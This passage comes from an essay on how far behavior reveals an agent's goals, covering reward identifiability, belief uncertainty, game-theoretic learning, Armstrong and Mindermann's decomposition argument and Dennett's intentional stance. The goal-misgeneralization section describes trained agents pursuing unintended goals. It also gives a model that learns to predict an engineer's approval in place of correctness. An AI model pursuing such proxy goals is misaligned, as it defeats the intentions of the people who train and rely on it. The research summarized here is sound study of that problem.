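$P_a$ is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, $P_\pi$ is the same table under the agent's policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state. The condition is that the agent could not do better in any state by choosing $a$ instead of the action it chose. This condition is a set of linear inequalities, so the reward functions that satisfy it usually fill a whole region.

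That region always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere. An agent with this reward function gets the same reward whatever it does, so any behavior is optimal and no series of experiments can rule the function out. Amin and Singh add that a method guaranteed to recognize an indifferent agent would have to misjudge some agents that do have preferences, because an indifferent agent may behave just like one of them.

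The units of reward are another source of ambiguity. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same preferences over four states, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius represent the same temperatures. Amin and Singh also proved that if two reward functions differ in any other way, they have different optimal policies in at least one environment.

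They call the ambiguity from constant rewards and units representational, and regard it as superficial. They call all other ambiguity experimental, meaning that two reward functions would lead to different behavior elsewhere, but the experiments so far have not distinguished them. The ambiguity between the cheese and the corner is experimental, and an observer who can choose the mazes can remove it.

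A change of units is harmless only under some assumptions. Amin and Singh assume that environments never end. In a maze that ends when the mouse reaches its goal, a large enough bonus for every step would give the mouse a reason to delay. The ambiguity also depends on how the agent plans, so Skalse and Abate characterize it separately for optimal agents and for two kinds of noisy agent. Under the softmax, an indifferent mouse takes each branch half the time, so seven straight turns toward the corner are 61 times as probable if the mouse wants the corner and turns toward it 90% of the time. Doubling every reward would raise that 90% to nearly 99%, so the scale of the rewards can also be inferred if the observer already knows the competence parameter $\alpha$. The observer needs to know $\alpha$ because doubling the rewards and halving $\alpha$ leaves every probability unchanged.

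Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the formula

$$r_\Phi(s,a) - r(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

The left side is the difference between the shaped reward and the original one for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The potential, $\Phi$, can be any bounded function that assigns a number to each state, $\gamma$ is again the discount factor, and the sum is the expected potential of the next state, $s'$. Shaping adds the potential of the current state to the reward and subtracts the discounted expected potential of the next state. Along any path these terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. The value of every action in a state $s$ therefore rises by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. This multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor, $e^{\Phi(s)}$,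 so the choice probabilities do not change.

Kang's planner is a version of the softmax in which the agent also earns a bonus for randomness in its choices. For this planner, with the transitions and the discount fixed, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping. Even unlimited data from one environment therefore cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ by shaping.

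Shaped rewards can represent very different motives. Suppose a mouse is in a box with two levers. Lever A opens a door to room X and lever B opens a door to room Y, and the mouse then stays in that room forever. One mouse gets a reward of 1 for pulling lever A and nothing for anything else. A second mouse has a shaped version of this reward, in which room X has a potential of 10 and every other potential is 0. Both mice have a discount factor of 0.9. The second mouse loses 8 when it pulls lever A and then gains 1 for every step it spends in room X. Those future steps are worth 9 when it pulls the lever, so lever A is worth 1 overall, as it is to the first mouse. Lever B is worth nothing to either. Both mice pull lever A 73% of the time, so no observer of this box could tell whether a mouse likes lever A itself or hates the lever and likes room X.

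Rewiring the doors so that lever A leads to room Y and lever B to room X makes the two mice behave differently. The first mouse keeps choosing as before. For the second, lever A is now worth −8 and lever B is worth 9, so it almost always pulls B. Making the mice less patient also separates them. With a discount factor of 0.5 and the original wiring, the future in room X is worth only 1 to the second mouse, which no longer outweighs the penalty for pulling lever A.

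Whether a shaped reward still produces the same behavior after the rewiring depends on what the reward is attached to. If the second mouse instead loses 9 on entering room X by either lever, and still gains 1 for pulling lever A, the two mice behave alike under both wirings, and only a change in the discount can tell them apart. When several reward functions fit the behavior equally well, econometricians often choose one by assumption. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, which Kang describes, the analyst fixes the reward for replacing the engine in advance. This gives a unique answer, but the behavior cannot confirm that the assumption was right.

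### Known goals and unknown beliefs

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do, because its actions also depend on what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far behavior constrains predictions in this case. They assume the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on others and on hidden factors, and chooses whatever maximizes expected utility according to that model. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, a number between 0 and 1. The agent is assumed to be "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

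Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The outcome also depends on whether the patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the system nor the observer can see a patient's type. The question is which treatment the system would choose for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. They describe two models that the system might have.

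| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | What works normally, in both models | What works at level 1, first model | What works at level 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | Level 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Level 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | Level 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | B | A |

The two models make the same predictions when the second drug is absent. When it is present, treatment B works for 80% of patients and treatment A for 20% under the first model, while A works for 80% and B for 40% under the second. With the same goal of helping as many patients as possible, the system would choose B under the first model and A under the second.

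Bellot and colleagues measure the uncertainty by the preference gap, the difference between the expected utilities that the agent assigns to two decisions. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already at level 1. B works for all of them and A for half, which gives B an advantage of 0.2 across the whole population. The record doesn't show how the other 60% would fare at level 1. B's expected utility minus A's could be as low as 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, if the system believes that A would work for all of them and B for none, or as high as 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, if it believes the opposite. The system could therefore prefer either treatment.

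Their first theorem generalizes this calculation. Suppose that an intervention sets some variables to the values $z$ and that the agent sees circumstances $c$. For each decision $d$, let $p_d$ be the observed probability that the circumstances are $c$ and the variables have the values $z$ anyway, $u_d$ the average utility in those cases, and $m_d$ the probability that the variables have other values. The lowest and highest values that the agent could believe $d$ to have in the new environment are then

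$$L_d = \frac{u_d\,p_d}{p_d + m_d}, \qquad H_d = \frac{u_d\,p_d + m_d}{p_d + m_d}$$

An observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ if and only if $L_d > H_{d^*}$ for some other decision $d$. These quantities all come from observed behavior. In the medical example, the system sees no other circumstances, so the denominators equal 1, and $L_d - H_{d^*}$ is −0.4 when $d$ is treatment B and −0.8 when $d$ is treatment A. If the treatments had worked equally often at level 1 but more than two thirds of patients had already been at that level, the difference for treatment B would have been positive, and the observer could have ruled out treatment A.

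Behavior narrows the range of possible gaps, since with no data each gap could be as low as −1. But by the theorem, whenever the inequality fails for every pair of decisions, two models exist that fit the record perfectly and recommend different acts. If Ann thinks the first model more probable and Bob the second, no further observation of patients without the drug will bring them to agree.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's beliefs are only approximately right, to within a distance of 0.1, the worst-case gaps in a simulation fall to −0.55 and −0.88. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that uses its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If patients who are healthy by the measurement are also healthy by the system's notion at least 90% of the time, their bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. The bounds return to −1 if the observer knows nothing about how the two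 notions are related, or if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what.

An observer cannot determine some of an agent's beliefs from its behavior. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Whatever the agent does, the possible values of this belief span an interval of width 1 that includes perfect fairness. An observer can therefore never conclude from behavior alone that the agent believes its decisions are unfair.

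### The coin at the end of the level

This ambiguity also arises when machine learning researchers train agents. Training rewards behavior, so the rewards cannot favor either of two goals that call for the same behavior throughout training. Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations of the consequences in deep reinforcement learning. The best known uses a game called CoinRun, with a coin at the end of the level. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, and only the coin earned it any points.

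When the agent ran past the relocated coin, it still avoided the game's enemies and obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills but appeared to be using them for something other than the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, a term they took from Rohin Shah and his coauthors, and attribute it to experimental ambiguity in Amin and Singh's sense. The agent did not ignore the coin completely, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent unable to see it would have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the experiment to explain how a system can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards.

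Two further experiments used mazes. In the first, the agent had to open chests with keys, and only opening a chest earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of which were now useless. In the second, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favoring color over shape.

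A few distinguishing situations can be enough to change the outcome. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. The share needed varies, however. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, standard training needed about 1% of such levels in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, and about 10% in one where it usually lay in the corner. They explain that training is never perfect, so if distinguishing levels are rare enough, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still score close enough to the best possible to count as well trained.

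Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies under every condition that occurs in training. They consider a training method that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended utility function and one that differs from it substantially elsewhere, the method may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one under new conditions. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because such an agent does everything in training that the intended agent would do. In one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict what the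 engineer would say, and the difference appears only when the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The lemma shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not how probable it is. It assumes that the training method favors no agent over another that does equally well, but real methods do. Langosco and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated training from different random starting points, so something about the network and the training procedure favored one goal over the other. This built-in tendency, or inductive bias, plays the same role in training as a prior does for an observer, and it determines which goal the agent learns when the rewards fit more than one.

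Brown and Young (2026) studied such tendencies in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular color and shape in mazes, training some agents in two stages with different objects. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. The training rewards had not determined these choices, but the agents made them fairly coherently. A single score per object for each agent correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. A simple model of the training history predicted the agents' preferences with good accuracy.

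These results give Ann and Bob another way to change their odds. The frozen-odds argument applies only to evidence from the behavior of one agent. If Ann and Bob know how the agent was trained and how similar agents turned out, they can use this evidence to revise the prior that the agent's own behavior leaves unchanged. But the other agents have to be similar in the right way. Brown and Young found that shape generally influenced their agents more strongly than color, while Langosco and colleagues found the reverse with the yellow gem. An observer who took her prior from one of these experiments would have made the wrong prediction in the other.

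### Moves that nobody makes

Game theorists found the same limit when they studied what players learn from repeated play. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who know their own payoffs and whose initial beliefs about one another's strategies rule out nothing that will actually happen. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, each player's forecasts of future play approach the true probabilities. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. But the players learn to predict only the moves they actually see, and they may remain wrong forever about how an opponent would respond to a move that nobody makes.

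In the same year, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine gave the name "self-confirming equilibrium" to a situation in which every player acts sensibly given her beliefs and never sees anything that contradicts them. In one of their examples, the first two of three players each get 1 if they both leave things alone. If either breaks the arrangement, the third player responds without knowing which of them did it. One response gives 3 to the first player and nothing to the second, and the other reverses these payoffs. Each of the first two players leaves things alone because she expects the response that would give her nothing. They cannot both be right about the third player, and if they agreed on the odds of the two responses, at least one of them would expect to gain by breaking the arrangement. Because neither breaks it, the third player never moves and the disagreement lasts.

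Unlike Ann and Bob, these players could settle their disagreement at any time with a single move, but they do not make it because each expects to lose by it. An observer who expects an agent to behave badly in a new situation has the same reason never to put it there, so she may never find out that she was wrong.

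## The view that even complete knowledge of behavior leaves the goal open

Ann and Bob could learn whether the mouse wants the cheese or the corner by moving the cheese, because they agree on how the mouse turns a goal into moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case without that agreement. Their observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, so she can learn nothing from seeing more behavior. She still has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner. They argue that neither behavior nor a preference for simple explanations determines this split. They were writing about people, who are irrational in systematic ways, but the argument applies to any agent whose competence is in question.

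### Any reward fits some planner

Let $p(R)$ be the policy that planner $p$ produces from reward function $R$. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $(p, R)$ is compatible with $\pi$. They prove it by choosing the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

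Every compatible pair gives the policy probability 1, so a Bayesian observer's odds between these pairs stay at their prior values. Observing the agent in new environments doesn't change those odds, because the policy already specifies how the agent behaves in all of them. Amin and Singh could remove most ambiguity about rewards through experiments only because they assumed that the agent always acts optimally.

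The choice of pair matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Let a helper's regret be the difference between the reward her policy earns for the agent and the most that any policy could earn. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that if the reward function could be anything, then whatever the helper does, some reward function makes her regret at least half of the largest regret possible. The reason is that what is best under $R$ is worst under $-R$. For any helper's policy $\sigma$, with $V_R$ standing for the expected total reward under $R$,

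$$\text{Reg}(\sigma, R) + \text{Reg}(\sigma, -R) = \max V_R - \min V_R$$

The right side is the largest regret possible under $R$, so at least one of the two terms on the left must be half of it or more.

### Five explanations of one mouse

Suppose Ann and Bob know that the mouse would head for the upper right corner in every possible maze, wherever the cheese is. The obvious explanation is that it wants to be in the corner and is good at getting there. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three others that they call degenerate, because each one copies the policy into the planner or into the reward. A fifth explanation reverses the obvious one: the mouse wants to stay out of the corner and is bad at staying out.

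| Planner and reward | What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Competent planner, reward for the corner | To be in the corner | Takes the best route to what it wants |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Heads for the corner whatever it wants |
| Greedy planner, reward for its own moves | To make each move that it makes | Takes the act with the highest immediate reward |
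| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for its own moves | To avoid each move that it makes | Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed competent planner, penalty for the corner | To stay out of the corner | Takes the worst route to what it wants |

At a fork with the cheese on the left and the corner on the right, the mouse turns right. The indifferent planner outputs "right" whatever the reward is. Under the greedy explanation, turning right is worth 1 and turning left 0, and the mouse turns right because it picks the action with the highest reward. Under the anti-greedy explanation, turning right is worth −1 and turning left 0, and the mouse turns right because it always picks the action with the lowest reward.

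All five explanations predict every move correctly, but how a helper should act depends on which one is true. If the mouse wants to reach the corner, she should carry it there. If it wants to stay out of the corner, she should block the way. If it wants only to make its own moves, carrying it would prevent that, and if it wants nothing, it doesn't matter what she does.

### Why a simplicity prior does not help

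Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate explanations can't be much more complicated than the sensible one, where complexity is the length in bits of the shortest description in a given language. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward gives the policy, and this takes only a short extra instruction. Another short instruction then turns the policy into each degenerate pair, such as "return this policy whatever the reward" or "give a reward of 1 for doing what this policy does". The shortest description of a degenerate pair is therefore never much longer than that of the simplest compatible pair.

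How much longer depends on the language, and this is where their condition of a "reasonable" language comes in. They define four operations on pairs. Three of them turn any pair into one of the degenerate pairs for the same policy, and the fourth negates both the planner and the reward. A language is $c$-reasonable if none of these operations $F_i$ ever adds more than $c$ bits:

$$K_L(F_i(p, R)) \le K_L(p, R) + c$$

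It follows that in a $c$-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs lie within $c$ bits of the simplest compatible pair. Any pair also lies within $c$ bits of its negation, because negating twice restores the original. The prior odds between "wants the corner and is good at getting it" and "wants to avoid the corner and is equally bad at it" therefore cannot exceed $2^c$ to 1 in either direction, and no behavior will change them.

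Both results are proved, but their force depends on the size of $c$. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if its $c$ feels intuitively low, and they concede that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and every rival is enormously long. Even with a modest $c$, a simplicity prior could heavily favor the sensible pair, provided that pair really is the simplest. Its four rivals in the table each have at least $2^{-c}$ times its weight, so its probability can be at most $1/(1 + 4 \times 2^{-c})$. This is two thirds for $c = 3$ and 99.6% for $c = 10$. In a language that uses 8 bits for each character, adding two minus signs adds 16 bits, which corresponds to odds of 65,536 to 1.

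### The part that is conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for people, any pair of planner and reward function that matches human judgments about rationality is substantially longer to describe than the shortest pair compatible with the behavior. They call this an informal proposition and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

One argument is that a sensible pair must contain much detail about bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. A sensible pair must specify how strong this effect is in each situation and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because the person never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy explanations, and every act is a mistake of the same size under the anti-greedy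 one.

They also argue that judgments of rationality depend on who is judging. People disagree about which answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, is rational, and some change their minds when they hear the case for the other answer. The way a person splits a policy thus reflects that person's culture and history, which the policy does not contain. Finally, they point out that philosophers and economists have long searched, without success, for a simple rule for extracting preferences from behavior.

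The argument from detail is incomplete because it shows only that the sensible pair is long, while the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest program that produces the policy. A human's policy is itself extremely complicated. If a brain contains something like goals and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for its behavior might have to describe both, and the sensible pair would then be little or no longer than that program. The corner-seeking mouse may be such a case, since "take the shortest path to the upper right corner" is probably about as short as any description of what it does.

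The disagreement is over whether a short rule could compute the biases from the policy. The sensible pair determines both the policy and how far each act falls short of the best one. If a short rule can compute these shortfalls from the policy, the sensible pair need not be much longer than the policy. Otherwise, it must be longer by roughly the information that the shortfalls add. The long search for such a rule is some evidence that none exists, but it is far from proof.

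Another objection is that the argument would apply equally to physics. Physicists also split what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and they could put everything into one or the other. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discusses a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence can count against the angels, but a physicist who believed in them would make the same predictions as everyone else, so the error would do no practical harm. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict identical behavior, but a machine built to satisfy one could act very differently from a machine built to satisfy the other. This reply explains why the problem is more serious for preferences, but it doesn't show that the simplest account is wrong.

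### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about the reward or the planner that she cannot derive from observation alone. They connect this to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

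How many assumptions an observer needs is an open question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic answer. In the optimistic answer, a programmer labels a few examples, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational", to teach a learning algorithm roughly what a preference is. The algorithm can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic answer, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. For instance, anchoring is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias.

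Armstrong argues that more data about people wouldn't help without such a starting point. A psychology paper about bias is itself human behavior, and an algorithm could predict every word of it while still assuming that its author was perfectly rational. Making the algorithm more intelligent wouldn't solve this problem, because it would have no prediction errors to correct.

### Charging differently for descriptions

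Several replies try to avoid normative assumptions or keep them small. The most direct keeps the simplicity prior but changes which descriptions it penalizes for length. Armstrong and Mindermann's prior already penalizes both the planner and the reward. Penalizing only the reward favors the indifferent explanation, whose reward is zero everywhere, while penalizing only the planner favors the greedy one, whose planner simply picks the action with the highest reward. Requiring the two descriptions to be about equally long rules out all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows mixtures that use the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in others.

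A prior that also penalizes running time is no better at ruling out the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy pair can be almost as fast if its planner can read the program that computes the reward, identify the policy inside it and run that policy only once, rather than once for every available act. All these schemes therefore still rely on the disputed claim that the sensible pair is the simplest by the chosen measure.

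### Restricting the planners

Most work on inferring rewards fixes the planner, as Ann and Bob did when they assumed that the mouse takes the right branch nine times in ten. This rules out the degenerate pairs, and the merging theorems apply again. Two observers who fix different planners can still draw different conclusions from the same record. The choice of planner is a normative assumption, and if it is false, the observer may become certain of the wrong goal.

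An example in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) can be adapted to the mouse. A short-sighted mouse that looks only four steps ahead goes to a nearby crumb because it never notices a large piece of cheese farther away. An observer who assumes a softmax planner concludes that the mouse values the crumb nearly as much as the cheese. In the paper's simulations, observers inferred the reward far less accurately when they assumed the wrong kind of irrationality than when they knew the actual kind.

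No realistic planner will be exactly right, so it matters how far a small error can shift the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate found that an observer who assumes a perfectly optimal agent has no protection against any error in that assumption. Assuming a softmax agent protects against several kinds of error, but not against even a slight mistake about how much the agent discounts later rewards. On a scale where the largest possible distance between two reward functions is 1, such a mistake can put the inferred reward 0.5 from the true one, however small the mistake is. Potential shaping causes this. Rewards that differ by shaping produce the same behavior at the agent's true discount factor. At any other discount factor, shaping leaves a remainder equal to the difference between the two factors times the expected potential of the next state. The potential can be arbitrarily large, so the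 remainder can be large even when the two factors are nearly equal.

These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can badly mislead the observer, but they note that their proof uses agents that are almost indifferent to everything, which they consider unlikely. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) likewise construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner. If those assumptions hold, an observer can make progress by improving her planner, even if she never perfects it.

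Even an observer who considers only a few possible planners may be unable to identify the goal. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, watched by an observer who sees the choices but not the payoffs. Suppose the user fails to notice one win in five. Slot machines that pay out 50% and 25% of the time then seem to her to pay out 40% and 20% of the time. She makes each choice with the same probability as an unbiased user whose machines really pay out at those lower rates, so watching her choices never changes the observer's odds between the two explanations.

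Biechy and colleagues proved that intervention can separate the two types of user when the bias depends on what the user already believes. If the biased user tends to disregard losses from a machine she trusts, the observer can force that machine to lose many times in a row. An unbiased user will stop playing it, while the biased user will continue. The test fails if the user's bias is to overlook wins, because she still registers the forced losses correctly. The user's response is new evidence only because the observer did not already know what it would be, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the whole policy. The test also relies on the observer considering only two planners, and it could not rule out a user who simply enjoys that machine.

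### Learning the planner from known goals

An observer who knows what an agent wanted in some cases can learn how it plans, then use that to infer its goals in other cases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated agents in small grid worlds. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to nearby temptations, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network used 7,000 cases with known rewards to learn how an agent planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. Acting on the inferred rewards earned just under 90% of the maximum on average. The same method earned 80% when it assumed noisy rationality and 67% when it assumed perfect rationality.

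Shah and colleagues also tried to learn the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards. When they first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent, the result was 86% of the maximum. Without that first step it was 3%, but this version was better at forecasting. For agents that planned perfectly, it correctly predicted 72% of moves in new mazes with the same rewards, against 64% for the version with the first step. Its planner and reward together fitted the behavior well, but the reward was useless by itself, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect.

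In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, without a planner. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm reached toward an object's intended destination without picking the object up. Using the rewards the network inferred, a second robot covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with enough examples and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred rewards approach the best estimate that the behavior allows.

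This approach can handle even an agent that reliably does the opposite of what it wants, as long as the labeled examples include such agents. Its guarantee holds only if the new behavior comes from the same distribution as the examples. Shah and colleagues similarly assume that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different kinds of task. In both sets of experiments, the known rewards came from a simulator. For real people, somebody has to judge what each person wanted, and those judgments put the normative assumptions into the data.

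### Knowing how the agent was built

Two programs can produce the same policy in different ways, so an observer who can read an agent's program has evidence that the policy alone doesn't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, a poker player who calls with a very strong hand against an opponent who is betting with great confidence. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he will probably win. Calling fits both explanations, but an observer who read her program could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from his confidence, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

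Reading the program this way assumes that a variable named "probability of winning" represents the probability of winning. A brain or a trained neural network has no such names, so the observer has to decide which parts to call beliefs and which to call goals, and faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again when interpreting the mechanism. Knowing the training reward is not enough either, as the example of the agent that ran past the coin shows. Knowledge of the mechanism can identify the goal if one part represents what the agent is after and another works out how to get it. If the mechanism has no such parts, there may be no fact about the goal for Ann and Bob to discover.

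## The view that leftover disagreement is not about a fact

Suppose Ann and Bob make identical forecasts but still disagree about what the mouse wants. Some philosophers think neither has to be wrong, although Ann and Bob both assume that at least one of them is. These philosophers hold that people attribute goals in order to predict behavior, so two attributions that predict equally well are both correct, and there is no further fact for Ann and Bob to disagree about.

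### Goals as tools for prediction

Dennett (1981) gives the best-known defense of this position in *True Believers*. In the method of prediction he calls the intentional stance, an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. He argues that any system whose behavior this method reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense.

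Dennett holds that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it predicts behavior is an objective fact, so goals are not a matter of opinion. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. If they don't also see the stockbroker as ordering 500 shares of General Motors, they miss a real pattern, because countless other finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

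But accurate prediction is not quite enough. Dennett rejects the claim that a lectern believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. The claim predicts the lectern's behavior perfectly, but he objects that everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. The greedy explanation of the corner-seeking mouse, that it wants to make exactly the moves it makes, has the same defect, because an observer has to know the moves before she can state the goal.

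### Two patterns in the same data

A decade later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counted a pattern as real if it allows some description of the data that is shorter than a full list. His example is a frame of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If they form regular black bars with a few errors, describing the bars and listing the errors takes fewer bits. The bars still count as a real pattern when a quarter of the dots are wrong, because an efficient code can list the errors in about 730 bits, but when half the dots are wrong, describing the bars saves no bits.

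A simplicity prior ranks descriptions of data by length, whereas Dennett requires only that a description be shorter than a full list of the data. Several different descriptions can meet that requirement.

He illustrates this with two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder for each prediction. If Brown claims that his pattern is the real one, Jones can answer that he is getting just as rich by making more bets.

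Dennett then has the two men interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones does not. Suppose Brown is right. Jones treats this as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Each man may continue to be right in some of their disagreements, with no pattern that would help either improve his interpretation. In that case, Dennett argues, no deeper fact decides which interpretation describes Ella's real beliefs and desires.

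One objection is that the evidence must favor Brown in the moments before Ella acts. Dennett agrees, but says the men could have predicted those moments earlier only by studying the details of her physical workings, which both had chosen to ignore to make prediction easier. He also accepts that some interpretations are wrong, such as one that can be saved only by claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

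A Bayesian calculation partly supports Dennett. Suppose each man gives a probability of 0.9 to the act his interpretation predicts, and each is right in half of their disagreements. Each disagreement then multiplies or divides the odds between the two interpretations by 9, equally often, so the odds never settle, however long the record. But a third observer who knew both interpretations could do better than either man by giving each act a probability of one half whenever they disagreed. Her surprise would be 1 bit per disagreement, while Brown's and Jones's would average about 1.74 bits. Both patterns are useful to her, as Dennett would expect, but neither is a complete account of Ella.

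The philosopher Donald Davidson also accepted that rival interpretations can be equally good, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same facts in different units. Dennett considers this a poor analogy because the two scales never lead to different predictions, while Brown's and Jones's interpretations do.

It is unclear how often such ties occur. Ella is imaginary, and *Real Patterns* gives no actual case of two interpretations that remained equally good over a long record. In 1981 Dennett thought the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations was "practically negligible" for human beings. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, where the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of deciphering it will both make sense.

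### Objections to measuring goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal, either by watching its behavior or by examining its internal states.

Among behavioral accounts, Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticize a definition that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. It counts a system as directed toward a goal to the extent that one can predict its actions by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if a maze contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good at reaching the cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one that is searching. They regard such cases as technical problems that researchers could fix, for example by first measuring the agent's capabilities.

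They consider granularity a more serious problem. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later. Someone can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and no general rule determines where to stop.

Another difficulty arises when agents respond to one another. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. Before choosing a direction, the first must decide whether the second is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An observer of the first mouse therefore has to model its model of the second, which may include a model of the first. The calculations quickly become intractable unless the observer makes strong assumptions, such as that the mice are playing a particular kind of game. This difficulty in measuring a goal doesn't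 show that there is no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves note that a failure to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

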